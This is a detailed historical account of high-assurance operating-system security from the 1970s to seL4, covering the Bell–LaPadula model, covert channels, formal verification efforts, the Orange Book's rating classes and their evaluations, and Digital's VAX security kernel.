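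In August 1976, according to Karger and Schell, the Air Force command above Schell's division ordered the division to end its computer security work. Schroeder and colleagues date the suspension to October, and Van Vleck traces the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Karger and Schell describe the work as successful, cheap by Pentagon standards and popular with users in all three services. By then the Pentagon was using the Access Isolation Mechanism, MIT had largely finished its experiments, and most of the specifications existed. Nobody had checked the specifications against the model, rewritten the supervisor or tried to certify the result. The work was therefore cancelled before anyone could learn whether the panel's plan would work on a full-sized system.

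### Thirty years later

By 2002 Karger and Schell believed that security had got worse. They wrote that Multics with its security enhancements had been fit only for closed sites with cleared users, while current products lacked many of its protections yet ran on the open internet. Most had been designed without security in mind, and their makers were trying to add it afterwards. Manufacturers said customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered them a mainstream product that had it.

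Karger and Schell illustrated the growth in complexity with SELinux, the NSA's addition of mandatory access control to the Linux operating system. In 1973, Multics ring 0 occupied about 628,000 bytes. The SELinux module and its example policy took about 1,767,000 bytes, 2.8 times as much, not counting the rest of the Linux kernel. They called these numbers "quite inexact", but the comparison is even looser than that suggests. Much of an SELinux policy is a table of rules about which programs may use which files, so its size partly reflects how finely it divides permissions. A long policy is hard to check, but it poses a different risk from a long privileged program.

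The short list of known flaws in Multics is weak evidence of how it would have stood up to the attacks that Windows faced, because few sites ran Multics and few attackers tried it. Van Vleck describes a system built for a locked machine room with trained and trusted operators, at a time when there were no public examples of hostile break-ins. The 1984 evaluation also left out its internet software. Skilled people searched Multics for flaws in 1973, 1974 and 1984, and they found serious ones each time.

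The objection is less of a problem for the claim about buffer overruns. The people searching for flaws in those years were experts who had the source code, and they reported many argument errors but hardly any overruns, as one would expect from the language and the hardware. So there is fair evidence that the design of Multics suppressed overruns, but much less evidence that Multics had few flaws overall. The objection doesn't affect the argument about trap doors, since Honeywell shipped one to the Pentagon.

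Karger and Schell also criticized later products for lacking Multics's mechanisms, a criticism Shapiro disputes in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* (2004). He thinks Multics lost for economic reasons. It reached the market in 1973, expensive and tied to special hardware, just as cheap minicomputers were spreading, and it could not move to them because they lacked segments and rings. He also argues that neither feature was necessary, because an ordinary processor with two privilege levels and memory divided into fixed-size pages is enough. One of his examples, a secure system from Gemini, is a poor choice because Karger and Schell cite that company's kernel as a rare product that did use the segments on Intel's processors. His other example, KeyKOS, which kept programs apart by running them as many small, isolated processes, fits better. Shapiro still agreed with Karger and Schell that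 neither Unix nor Windows had kept the security foundations of Multics or found a successful replacement.

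## The first attempts to prove an operating system secure, 1973 to 1982

Project Guardian's researchers planned to check their Multics kernel against a mathematical model of the military classification rules, but the Air Force ended the work before they could. Several other teams were attempting the same thing, mostly on smaller machines, and hopes were high. In January 1973 Schell, Peter Downey and Gerald Popek wrote that it was their "firm belief" that "we can have secure shared systems in the next few years".

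David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed the best-known model for Schell's division between 1972 and 1976. According to CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, Bell's only instruction was to produce a mathematical model of computer security.

### The Bell–LaPadula model

The model gives every subject and object a security level. A level has a classification, such as Secret, and may also have compartments, such as nuclear weapons. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. A Top Secret level without the nuclear weapons compartment therefore does not dominate a Secret level with it.

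A subject can hold an object open in several modes. Read lets it view the contents, append lets it alter them without viewing, and write lets it do both. A state of the system is secure if three conditions hold:

- *Simple security property* (no reading up): a subject may view an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's.
- *\*-property*, pronounced "star property" (no writing down): if a subject is viewing one object and altering another, the level of the one it alters must dominate the level of the one it views.
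- *Discretionary security property*: the access matrix must permit every access in progress.

Suppose that a planner with a Secret clearance has a Secret schedule open for reading, and that the matrix gives her every right to every file. The other two conditions then settle what else she can do:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a Top Secret mission file | refused | Secret does not dominate Top Secret |
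| Read an Unclassified file | allowed | Secret dominates Unclassified |
| Append to the mission file | allowed | Top Secret dominates Secret |
| Write to the mission file | refused | writing includes viewing |
| Append to an Unclassified file | refused | Unclassified does not dominate Secret |

These conditions let the planner add to a file she cannot read because they protect secrecy, not accuracy, and she learns nothing about the file's contents by adding a line.

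The ban on writing down matters more for her colleague who has a Top Secret clearance, because it stops a Trojan horse in his text editor from copying the mission file into a Secret file that the planner can open. Paper systems had no such rule because people were trusted not to copy secrets into the wrong folder. Bell (1974) justified the rule in *Secure Computer Systems* by arguing that when a program puts Top Secret text into a Secret file, the file is still labeled Secret, so the system can no longer control what happens to that text.

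The 1974 version also reduced the checking needed to enforce the rule. It gave each subject a current level, no higher than its clearance, and the kernel compared that with the file's level instead of checking every file the subject had open. A program could read at or below its current level, append at or above it, and write only at that level. To write an Unclassified memo, an officer with a Top Secret clearance had to work at the Unclassified level and could not read anything higher while doing so.

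Bell and LaPadula then proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and each of its operations turns a secure state into another secure state, then every state it reaches is secure. Designers could therefore check the kernel's operations one at a time, without considering the order in which users might call them. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel that followed the model precisely was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never contemplated.

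### System Z and the limits of the theorem

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory attacked the theorem in 1985 with an imaginary computer called System Z. When anyone makes any request, System Z lowers every label to the lowest level and gives everyone every right. If the planner asks for the mission file, the file becomes Unclassified and she reads it. Every state of System Z meets the three conditions, so it counts as secure under the theorem.

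Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, replied that the model had never been presented as capturing everything people mean by security. Anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule that labels never change, known as tranquility, which the first version of the model had included. He also thought that some systems needed to be able to change labels. For example, forward observers, soldiers who work close to the enemy, might carry a computer that erases all its files and marks them Unclassified when the soldiers are about to be captured.

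Bell's example supports him less than it seems to. The soldiers' computer is safe only because it overwrites the files before relabelling them, and he concedes that the model doesn't show the overwriting. Nothing in the model therefore distinguishes this computer from one that relabels the files with their contents intact. He was right that a model can be useful without being complete, and designers who found System Z's operation on their list of rules could remove it. But McLean's objection counts against Schell's claim, because a kernel can follow the model precisely and still disclose everything.

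The problem with System Z is easy to spot because the system has only one operation, but Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no method can detect such problems in every system. They asked whether the commands that change an access matrix, for instance by creating a file or passing on a right, could ever leak a given right, meaning put it into a cell that did not already contain it. They showed that one can write commands that make the matrix imitate any computer program and leak the right if and only if that program stops. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, so none can decide for every matrix and list of commands whether a right can leak.

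The theorem concerns the spread of rights in a matrix, although MacKenzie and Pottinger present it as a result about programs that leak their customers' data. It does not rule out proofs about particular systems, including any system with simple enough commands. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules with fixed labels, a Secret user can never read a Top Secret file, however the matrix changes, which is a good reason to prefer rules that users cannot relax.

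### Programs that had to break the rules

Those rules were awkward in practice for a print spooler, the program that queues files for the printers. To print a Top Secret file, the spooler must read it, so it must run at Top Secret. But it must also put Secret and Unclassified files into the queues for printers at those levels, and the \*-property forbids a Top Secret program from writing there. The only way to obey the rule was to provide a completely separate path to the printer for each level.

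MITRE ran into difficulties of this kind when it tried to apply the model to a small kernel for the PDP-11/45, a minicomputer. Bell admitted in 1974 that he had treated every program as one that might mix information from different levels. His revision applied the \*-property only to untrusted subjects. Designers could exempt a program as a *trusted subject* only if they demonstrated that it would never mix levels.

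Because of the exemption, the kernel will let a Top Secret page through if a flaw in the spooler sends it to the Unclassified queue. The spooler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the backup and network programs, and someone has to prove that each one behaves correctly even when a hostile user attacks it. In SCOMP, a later Honeywell system, the trusted software outside the kernel came to about 10,000 lines, as long as the kernel.

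The Navy met the problem in the Military Message Experiment of the late 1970s, which tested electronic messaging at a headquarters in Hawaii. The message system, SIGMA, behaved as though it ran on a Bell–LaPadula kernel. Strict enforcement would have made it nearly unusable, because an officer reading a Secret message could not have copied an unclassified paragraph into an unclassified reply. SIGMA's developers added a trusted program that asked the user to confirm such transfers, but users tended to confirm them without understanding what they were approving. In 1984 Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and McLean, all of the Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a different model, in which one message could contain parts at different classification levels.

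### Covert channels

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, introduced the term "covert channel" into the open literature in 1973. He was thinking of customers who bought time on someone else's computer, but military researchers already knew of the problem. A Trojan horse running at Top Secret can't write to an Unclassified file, but it may be able to affect something that an Unclassified program can observe.

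MacKenzie and Pottinger's example uses a file lock. Most shared systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose a Top Secret Trojan horse and an Unclassified program agree on an Unclassified file and a timetable of one attempt per second. The Trojan horse reads the file to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. Each second, the Unclassified program tries to write to the file:

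| Second | Trojan horse | Attempt to write | Bit received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves the file alone | succeeds | 0 |
| 2 | reads the file | refused | 1 |
| 3 | leaves the file alone | succeeds | 0 |
| 4 | leaves the file alone | succeeds | 0 |
| 5 | reads the file | refused | 1 |
| 6 | leaves the file alone | succeeds | 0 |
| 7 | reads the file | refused | 1 |
| 8 | reads the file | refused | 1 |

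The result, 01001011, is the ASCII code for the letter K. At this rate, 1,000 characters take about two and a quarter hours. Neither program breaks the model's rules, because a Top Secret program may read an Unclassified file and an Unclassified program may write to one. The message travels through the lock, which the model does not count as an object.

Designers could remove the channel by letting the Unclassified program write at any time, but then the Top Secret reader might see a file change while reading it. Giving the reader a private copy would avoid this but take extra memory and time. Programs can also signal through the processor, disks and memory they share. For example, one program can hold the processor until an agreed clock time, and another can learn that time from when it next gets to run. Other users' activity makes such signals noisy but does not eliminate them.

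The system's own records were another source of leaks. A file's name may be Secret, and anybody who can read the directory listing it can see the name. W. L. Schiller's first design for the MITRE kernel applied the model only to data and required designers to find every channel through these records by hand. He later wrote that doing this systematically amounted to modeling the records. His revised design of 1975 applied the same labels to directories as to files.

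The System Development Corporation, which had built ADEPT-50, found covert channels in its version of an IBM operating system for the System/370. Its researchers concluded that in practice they could only reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". The acceptable rate depends on the secret. One bit per second is too slow for copying a large collection of documents, but it is enough to leak a 56-bit encryption key in under a minute.

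### What a proof had to cover

Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, explained in 1980 where a secure system could go wrong. Stephen Walker ran the Pentagon's computer security research, and he rated the risk at each layer from the policy down to the electronics:

| Layer | What could go wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | The rules do not suit the organisation | moderate |
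| Specification | The design does not enforce the policy | high |
| Program | The code does not do what the specification requires | high |
| Machine code | The compiler translates the program wrongly | moderate |
| Machine instructions | The processor carries out an instruction wrongly | low, except in security hardware |
| Circuits | A basic logic function fails | low |
| Device physics | The electronics misbehave | very low |

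A *design proof* shows that the specification satisfies the policy, and a *code proof* shows that the program satisfies the specification. Walker wrote that proving a compiler correct was beyond the state of the art, so builders had to rely on testing the compiler instead. Neither kind of proof would have detected Karger and Schell's corrupted compiler.

### Five projects

SRI International, a research institute in California, began work on its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The team designed a complete operating system rather than only a kernel, because they thought a kernel tied its users to one security model. The design used capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name an object and grant rights to it. The team divided the system into a hierarchy of modules, and the full formal specification filled 400 pages. They did much of the work needed to show that the specification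 enforced a version of the Bell–LaPadula model and a similar set of rules against improper changes to data, but they did much less on the code. In their 1980 report, they suggested reading the initials as "potentially secure operating system", because the design might some day receive a full proof.

Researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) started work in 1974 on a kernel for the PDP-11, and later adapted it to run Unix. They concentrated on verifying the lowest-level code and gave less attention to specifications. They verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and claimed that they could have verified the rest with enough resources. This may have been true if the rest was no harder to verify, but they never completed the work.

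The Pentagon nevertheless took the UCLA and MITRE versions of Unix as evidence that it could order a production system. The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was to run on the larger PDP-11/70 and look like Unix to existing programs. Ford Aerospace and TRW produced competing designs between August 1977 and April 1978, and Ford won the contract to build the system by the autumn of 1980. The plan called for a formal proof of the design but only selected proofs about the code, with rigorous testing in place of the missing proofs. Devices such as disks could access memory directly on a PDP-11, so the software that controlled them also had to be trusted, which made the kernel larger.

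KVM/370, the System Development Corporation's project for IBM machines, used a kernel to separate several copies of an ordinary operating system running on one computer. The corporation began work in 1976 and demonstrated a preliminary version in October 1979. Walker expected it to be ready for particular military uses by late 1980, with its covert channels narrowed but not closed.

Autodin II mattered most in practice because it was meant to be the Pentagon's network for sending data at several classification levels. One bidder, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, proposed little more than adding encryption to a network like the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In late 1976 the Pentagon chose Western Union's team, which included Ford Aerospace and the System Development Corporation and promised a secure kernel and formal verification. The Pentagon's request had not adequately defined either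 term, and the parties ended up in court over what "formal specification" meant.

Clark Weissman, who had led the ADEPT-50 work, told Pottinger what went wrong in his corporation's early verification efforts, including Autodin II. The corporation first gave formal specifications to programmers, who treated them as code and could not understand them. It then gave the job to skilled mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The program was finished before the specification, or as Weissman put it, "Code won". The programmers had departed from the design without updating it, so the mathematicians derived the specification from the finished program, too late for it to guide the design.

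Autodin II eventually gained its security certification, but two and a half years late. There were also worries about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled it and revived the approach based on encryption. The difficulty of proof was therefore only one cause of the failure.

### The cost of proof

The best figures on productivity come from a program that did get a complete code proof, the Encrypted Packet Interface. Researchers verified this network security program of more than 4,000 lines with Gypsy, a set of tools from the University of Texas. W. D. Young and J. McHugh estimated in 1987 that a highly trained specialist doing this kind of work verified perhaps two to six lines per day, and that there were fewer than 200 such specialists.

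At 220 working days a year, 4,000 lines would take one specialist three to nine years. The 26,000 lines that would have remained in the Multics kernel would take one specialist 20 to 60 years, or a tenth of all the specialists one to three years. This generously assumes that a large program is no harder per line than a small one. The Anderson panel had budgeted $300,000 for certifying its kernel, which would have bought twelve and a half years of work at the $2,000 a month it allowed for an attacker's time.

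By these figures, a code proof was expensive but not absurd for a government that was supposedly losing $100 million a year. It was harder to fix the shortage of people and the habit of changing programs before their proofs were finished.

### Design proof or code proof

The Pentagon responded to slow progress by requiring less proof. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a rating scale whose two highest levels required proofs about the code. The Pentagon's Orange Book, which grew out of such proposals, required only a proof of the design, even for its highest rating.

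Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading programs for checking proofs, objected in 1985 that a program with a verified design was "unworthy of trust" until somebody had shown that the running program implemented that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification, a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof".

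Peter Neumann of SRI took the opposite view, although he and Boyer had both signed the PSOS report. He told an interviewer in 1994 that proving everything from the hardware up was untenable, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time the proof was finished. He also considered a code proof irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He valued proof mainly as a way to find flaws, and he thought looking for them in the design would bring the quickest benefit.

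Neumann was partly answering a different question from Boyer and Moore. He asked where a limited amount of effort would do the most good, and he had a strong case. But a customer who sees the word "proved" wants to know whether his machine will keep his secrets, and on that question Boyer and Moore were right. The 1984 evaluation of Multics supports them, since Olin Sibert regarded its five serious flaws as programming errors, which a design proof would have missed. Weissman's experience also shows that their worry about separate teams was realistic. The seL4 kernel got the kind of code proof they wanted only in 2009.

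## The Orange Book and the market for high-assurance systems

In the late 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was helping to fund four secure operating systems: KVM/370, KSOS, SCOMP and the UCLA version of Unix. Lipner points out that research contractors were building all of them. Honeywell sold computers to the general public, but it had given SCOMP to its government contracts division. Even if all four projects succeeded, the military would own a few unusual systems that hardly anybody else used.

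Manufacturers stopped making the hardware for such systems, developers moved to other projects, and eventually nobody understood the software well enough to maintain it. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer gives this as the reason the Pentagon turned to commercial products. He was chief scientist of the centre the Pentagon created to assess those products.

Stephen Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, wanted manufacturers to build security into the products they sold to everyone. The government would publish criteria, examine each product free of charge and publish a list of ratings. Manufacturers could advertise their ratings, and procurement officers could require a rating in purchase specifications. Lipner could not establish exactly how Walker got the idea. One participant traced it to a 1977 workshop on auditing,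 but the workshop's report does not explicitly call for it. Manufacturers seem to have disliked grading less than building to government specifications. The plan would work only if customers wanted highly rated products.

The NSA was the obvious body to do the grading, but the way it worked with contractors did not suit the plan. When it needed encryption equipment, it chose the technology, cleared the contractor's staff and told the firm exactly what to make. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Walker began in early 1980 to promote a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. When he told the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, that August, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent it. Inman then offered to house the centre at the NSA and agreed not to run it like the agency's encryption work. He had already settled this privately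 with Walker's superior. The centre opened at the NSA in 1981, with Roger Schell as deputy director.

### The classes

The people drafting the criteria disagreed about how to structure them. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers choose the features and assurances that suited each application. A system that only processed fixed transactions, for example, would not need everything that a general time-sharing system did. Schell wanted a short series of classes, each including everything in the class below. According to Schaefer, Schell argued from his experience of Pentagon purchasing that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot judge which of two technical designs better fits an application. They therefore needed to be able to ask for a given class or higher. Schell won the argument. Daniel Edwards, who had identified the Trojan horse, then suggested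 labels modelled on bond ratings. Within each letter, higher numbers marked higher classes, so nobody could later add a class below a division's minimum.

The centre circulated a first draft in May 1982 and published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in an orange cover, in August 1983. The Pentagon made it an official standard in December 1985. The table gives the main additions at each step, with the examples the 1982 draft used to illustrate each class.

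| Class | Features added | Assurance added | Example in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | none (for products that failed) | |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their data | The system protects itself from users' programs | Unix |
| C2 | The system records what each person does and clears old data from reused storage | Tests of these features and a short account of the design | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
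| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and data | An informal policy model, and repair of serious flaws found by attack teams | A modified GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything visible outside the trusted computing base, and limits on covert channels | A formal policy model, a structured design and strict control of changes | The Pentagon's Multics |
| B3 | Lists of people who may not use a file | A reference monitor, and a convincing argument that the specification fits the model | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced |
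| A1 | none | A formal specification, a proof that it satisfies the model, and protected delivery to customers | SCOMP, KSOS, KVM/370 |

Up to B1, customers paid mostly for features. From B2 upward, they paid increasingly for evidence that the system was secure, and the step from B3 to A1 added only evidence. A1's rule on protected delivery addressed the kind of attack that Karger and Schell had demonstrated when Honeywell shipped the Pentagon a trap door they had planted.

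The drafts also had a class A2, which required a proof of the program itself. Developers of an A2 system would have needed security clearances and would have had to analyse the hardware and compiler as well. A2 was the only class above D for which the 1982 draft named no example. Schaefer writes that the drafters removed it in 1983 because nobody could yet meet its requirements, and because the requirements would have needed rewriting if code proof ever became practical. They replaced it with a page about what might lie "beyond" A1.

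Even proving a design was difficult. The developers of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, did much of the analysis by hand because they found the proof tools slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely. The centre endorsed three sets of tools and required their owners to convert them to run on its Multics machine, just as researchers were moving to their own computers. The endorsed tools also became subject to export controls. Walker complained to the NSA's management that its staff were killing technology they should have been promoting.

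The centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2 soon, add labels to reach B1, and then build new systems for B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They assumed that customers everywhere would want mandatory controls like those in the Bell–LaPadula model once they could buy them.

### How the evaluations went wrong

IBM's RACF, which the draft had used as an example of C2, completed its evaluation in 1984 and received C1. It was the only product ever to get that rating. Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centred on reused storage. A newly created file could contain data from a deleted one, and IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who presented the certificate, says instead that IBM let customers turn off the security records to improve performance. Lipner found no document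 that settles the matter. Both explanations may be true, and in both IBM put speed ahead of the requirement. ACF2, the competing product, reached C2 at about the same time.

Other examples from the draft would have done worse. Unix let a file's owner set permissions only for himself, one group and everybody else, which was too coarse even for C2 unless the system had very few users. KVM/370 had the structure and design proofs that A1 required. But it separated whole virtual machines, each running its own operating system as if on a separate computer, and its kernel couldn't identify which person inside one was using a file. Schaefer thinks it would have received a D because it failed requirements as low as C1.

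The wording also caused disputes. C2 required controls over "named objects", such as files and programs. It was unclear whether these included, for example, a message queue that the system identified by a number. If they did, the manufacturer had to give the queue access controls and record its use, which could mean changes throughout the operating system. Evaluators and manufacturers also argued over whether operators in a locked machine room had to log in like anyone else. Some of these arguments took place in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

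The drafters couldn't settle such disputes, because they had assumed a shared vocabulary and found that they disagreed about what they had meant. For example, the B3 criteria didn't specify which list took precedence if a file's list of permitted users included Alice and its list of forbidden groups included her group. Schaefer says that the drafters had not noticed the problem, and that to his knowledge nobody ever resolved it satisfactorily. After August 1983 the centre's management refused to reopen the text while it sought the military services' agreement, so Schaefer and his colleagues had to defend criteria they knew to be flawed.

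The centre treated each ruling as a precedent. A ruling could take weeks, months or years, and manufacturers meanwhile had to choose a design or wait. Rulings tended to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". The evaluators could seldom help manufacturers, because the government's lawyers worried about officials appearing to direct a company's work. Many of the evaluators were also recent graduates with less experience than the developers they were judging. Some manufacturers abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete during the evaluation. Those that finished the evaluation often received a rating for a version several releases behind the one on sale.

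Documentation became a separate burden. The criteria for C2 and B1 required little more than manuals, test records and a brief explanation of how the system protected itself. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents, saying they could not understand the products without them. The complaint was fair, because commercial documentation was often patchy or out of date. But manufacturers responded by hiring people to write descriptions of finished software, and developers did not use the descriptions. Clark Weissman's mathematicians had similarly derived their specification from a finished program.

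### Digital's VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation made the most serious attempt by a large manufacturer to reach A1. It began work on a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype in 1984. Paul Karger, who had broken into Multics with Schell, was one of the designers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) described the nearly finished system.

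Digital's customers already had software for VMS, its main operating system. To support that software, the designers built a kernel that imitated the VAX processor, which was simpler than VMS and changed less often. An imitation of VMS itself would have cost about as much to develop as VMS, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. Customers who wanted Unix would have needed a separate imitation of Unix. The kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer, and each could run either VMS or Digital's version of Unix with few modifications.

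The kernel gave every virtual machine and every virtual disk a label for secrecy and another for integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. A virtual machine could both read and write a disk only if their labels matched. An intruder who took over VMS in an Unclassified machine controlled that machine but could reach others only through shared disks. The kernel did not depend on VMS being free of flaws. But it treated each virtual disk as a single object, so a user with Secret and Unclassified files had to keep them on separate disks.

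VAX processors had four levels of privilege, like the rings of Multics, and VMS used all of them. The kernel needed the most privileged level for itself, which left three for a guest that expected four. The designers solved this with what they called ring compression:

| Level the guest believes it is using | Level it really uses |
|---|---|
| kernel | executive |
| executive | executive |
| supervisor | supervisor |
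| user | user |

Some VAX instructions would have shown a guest operating system the real privilege level at which it was running. Digital therefore changed the microcode, the built-in program that controls the processor, so that these instructions either returned the level the guest was meant to see or passed control to the security kernel. Inside a virtual machine, the guest's kernel level was no longer protected from its executive level. This did little harm, because VMS already let executive-level programs enter the kernel level at any time, and Digital's Unix did not use the executive level.

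The designers arranged the kernel in layers and forbade lower layers to call higher ones. Much of this design came from MIT's work on the Multics kernel, including the division of processor-sharing into two parts, which Project Guardian had not finished testing. A Trojan horse in VMS could still alter a manager's command on its way to the kernel. To prevent this, the manager had to press the Break key, which no untrusted program could intercept. The kernel then displayed what it was about to do and asked for approval. This protected only managers who understood the message, and SIGMA's users often had not understood theirs.

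The kernel had 48,785 executable statements, 29,245 of them in Pascal, 8,065 in PL/I and 11,475 in assembly language. That was nearly twice Project Guardian's goal of 26,000 lines, though lines and statements are not quite the same measure. Specialists had proved two to six lines a day on the Encrypted Packet Interface, and at that rate proving the kernel's code would have taken 37 to 111 person-years. A1 did not require a proof of the code, and Digital's team was instead proving properties of the formal specifications it had written.

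The system was usable enough that on a typical day about 40 engineers and managers worked on virtual machines running on the kernel. Karger and colleagues believed that no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team. Digital began field tests with customers in late 1989. By then many VAX sites used Ethernet, a fast local network, but the kernel could reach a network only through terminal lines, and each connection could carry data at only one security level. Export controls also threatened to limit foreign sales.

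Digital cancelled the project in 1990, before the centre had finished its evaluation. Lipner, who had moved from MITRE to Digital, made the decision and attributes it to an insufficient market. The kernel never received a rating or faced real attackers, so nobody knows whether it would have been as secure as its designers hoped. The cancellation still counts against the Pentagon's plan, because the plan was meant for companies like Digital.

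### Too few buyers

SCOMP reached A1, but Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of them. In 1984, Pentagon contractors began work on Blacker, a set of encryption devices for the network that the Pentagon had chosen in place of Autodin II. They obtained an A1 rating in 1991. Blacker had a customer from the beginning, so its developers could spend seven years on it, which a commercial manufacturer could not have done. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers in the mid-1980s, then gave it to Walker's new company instead of continuing to market it.

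Purchasing rules caused some of the weak demand. Once Multics had its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to specify a B2 system. The procurement officer refused because only Multics could meet the requirement, which made it anticompetitive. Buyers therefore could not require B2 until another product had the rating, and a manufacturer thinking of building one would have seen no orders for B2 systems. Schell had designed the rating levels to make procurement officers' work easier, but he and his colleagues never asked experienced officers to review the text.

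Other buyers asked for more security than they needed. Schaefer saw many contracts that required an A1 system where B1 would have been enough, because everybody at the site had clearance for almost everything on the machine. One specified A2, a class that did not exist, so that the purchase would not become obsolete. Most of the centre's own managers refused to use any rated product, including the centre's Multics, because they found such systems unfriendly.

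Lipner's record of completed evaluations shows how far manufacturers climbed:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 56 | 76 |

By 1990 Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with ratings of B2 or above. The other B2 product was a local network. The later figures overstate the number of distinct systems in the high classes, because they count several versions of SCOMP and two of the Xenix system. Lipner knew of no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the centre changed its emphasis.

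### From "C2 by '92" to the Common Criteria

The change came in the late 1980s, under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 government policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks the centre's leaders had probably accepted by then that mandatory controls were awkward to use, especially for e-mail between people with different clearances. By 1990 it was also clear that commercial customers did not want them.

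Lipner judges that the initiative worked, since most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems rated and agencies could hardly buy anything else. His figures only partly support this. C2 evaluations rose from 12 in the first seven years to 20 in the next eight, and the busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline. Most of the growth was at B1, where manufacturers often submitted new versions of the same product.

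The American scheme accepted only American manufacturers, and other countries set up their own schemes. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic then had to have its product evaluated twice. Governments therefore agreed on the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart at the end of the decade. Under the Common Criteria, groups of buyers or experts can write a "protection profile", a set of requirements for one type of product. Claybrook had proposed a similar approach, which Schell had defeated. Lipner reported in 2015 that 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results.

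For some years the new evaluations resembled the old ones, with the same heavy documentation and frequent rulings. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial products, and they found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is strong evidence against the value of the lower classes, where nearly all the products were, but it is little evidence either way about B3 or A1, because outsiders had few such systems to attack.

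The countries in the scheme eventually concluded that studying design documents brought no benefit, and turned to narrow lists of features with tests for each. In March 2014 the American body that had taken over from the Pentagon's centre announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on it would test only specified features. A buyer can learn from such tests that a login screen works as described, but not how much effort an attacker would need to get round it.

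### Two verdicts

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He thinks it drew researchers and some manufacturers into work on mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and access controls that customers never used. The government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. He credits the programme with making manufacturers more aware of security and with starting international cooperation on evaluation. Most systems now have the features that C2 required, but he leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

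Schaefer defends the criteria and mostly blames the way the centre applied them. He argues that manufacturers would not have built trusted systems without a published standard to aim at, and that it had to appear no later than the 1980s. He thinks Schell was right about the ladder, because buyers cannot compare many slightly different protection profiles. In his account, slow and overcautious evaluations drove manufacturers away by making the cost and duration unpredictable. He also considers later products much worse, with privileged kernels of millions of lines and almost nothing on sale to match the Multics of 1985.

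Both men have a stake in the argument. Lipner's emphasis on the market also justifies his decision about the VAX kernel, and Schaefer helped write the text he defends. Lipner has the better evidence about demand. Digital, IBM and Honeywell all built high-assurance systems and found few buyers. Faster evaluations would have cut their costs but would not have made commercial customers want military labels.

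But Lipner's criticism of mandatory controls does not apply equally to assurance. Schaefer points out that the architecture required from B2 upward resists whole classes of attack, even on a machine where all the data is at one level. A bank with no use for Secret and Top Secret labels might still have valued that resistance. Under the Orange Book, however, anyone who wanted the engineering of B3 also had to take the labels of B1. Schaefer partly concedes this problem when he regrets that the drafters never wrote down which requirements mattered most. He thinks manufacturers might have produced more A1 systems if the drafters had done so. He did not expect anyone to try again, since he doubted that a manufacturer would write a completely new operating system when customers expected it to run everything from wireless games to films.

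## seL4, an operating system kernel with a finished proof

The Orange Book's drafters removed class A2 in 1983 because nobody could yet prove an operating system's code correct. In 2009 a Sydney team from NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) did so for a small kernel called seL4. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step and lets its user type "sorry" in place of a missing one. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they knew of no earlier proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel. An older finished proof, for a kernel called KIT, covered 320 lines of artificial assembly language.

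### Why the kernel is small

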